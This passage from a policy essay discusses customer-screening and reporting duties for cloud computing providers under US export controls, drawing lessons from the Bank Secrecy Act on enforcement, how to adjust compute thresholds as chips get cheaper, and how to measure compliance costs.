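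Even a single agency can ask for customer information in several ways. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that an exporter must describe the buyer's KYC procedures and list its intended remote users in certain countries. These duties apply to a particular licence and are separate from the November rule's checks. Providers with customers abroad may also face other governments' forms, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends harmonising identity checks with allies in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*.

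Providers can fill in a short form mechanically, and a single examiner can be overwhelmed. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. They think the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would not fully close the gap. Firms may ignore a reporting duty that nobody enforces. According to Egan and Heim, few banks complied with the BSA's reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

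### Thresholds that keep up with chips

The threshold for banks' cash reports has been $10,000 since the 1970s, so inflation has made banks report payments of ever smaller real value. Better chips would likewise bring ever cheaper computing jobs over a fixed computing threshold, and would do so faster. If the price of computing halved every two years, the operations that cost $11 million today would cost less than $3 million in four years. A provider would need only 250 chips four times as fast as an H100 to supply those operations in eight months.

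Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly, and CSET also recommends a threshold that the Bureau can adjust. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tying the threshold to a known quantity, such as the computing power produced each year. If output doubled, the threshold would double too. The provider with twenty customers would change one number in its billing system each year.

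Raising the threshold automatically would stop the rule from covering ever more customers, but a model that was dangerous when it took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train is still dangerous when chips get cheaper. Better methods may also let developers train an equivalent model with fewer operations. Egan and Heim therefore thought the threshold might have to fall, although better defences against misuse could justify raising it. Adjusting the threshold takes judgement that a formula cannot supply, and frequent changes would take up small firms' time.

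The savings from a higher threshold also depend on the cost of each check. Doubling banks' reporting thresholds would have saved roughly 2 percent of AML costs, because the reports are cheap. Tracing a company's owners costs far more than filling in a cash report, so cloud providers may save a larger share than banks would have.

### Measuring costs from the start

GAO published its task-by-task compliance costs for banks of different sizes in 2020, 50 years after Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act. Without such data, officials can miss much of the cost, as FinCEN seems to have done with suspicious activity reports. The banks' experience is therefore a reason to measure cloud providers' costs early, even if the amounts would differ. Egan and Heim had little cost data and cited LexisNexis's worldwide total for 2022, which cannot show how a duty would affect a small firm.

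The yearly certification in the 2024 proposal could include a few questions about revenue, staff hours, outside fees and the number of customers checked. If the officer kept a record of hours, the provider with twenty customers could answer them in an hour or two. The Department would need to collect some figures before the duties began, as a baseline. Ağca and colleagues lacked one when they studied the tougher bank enforcement of 2012.

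Firms that want lighter rules may exaggerate, so officials should also visit a sample of them, as GAO did. They would first need a list of providers, which the Department did not have when it drafted the 2024 proposal. The form could also ask how many checks led a provider to refuse or report a customer.
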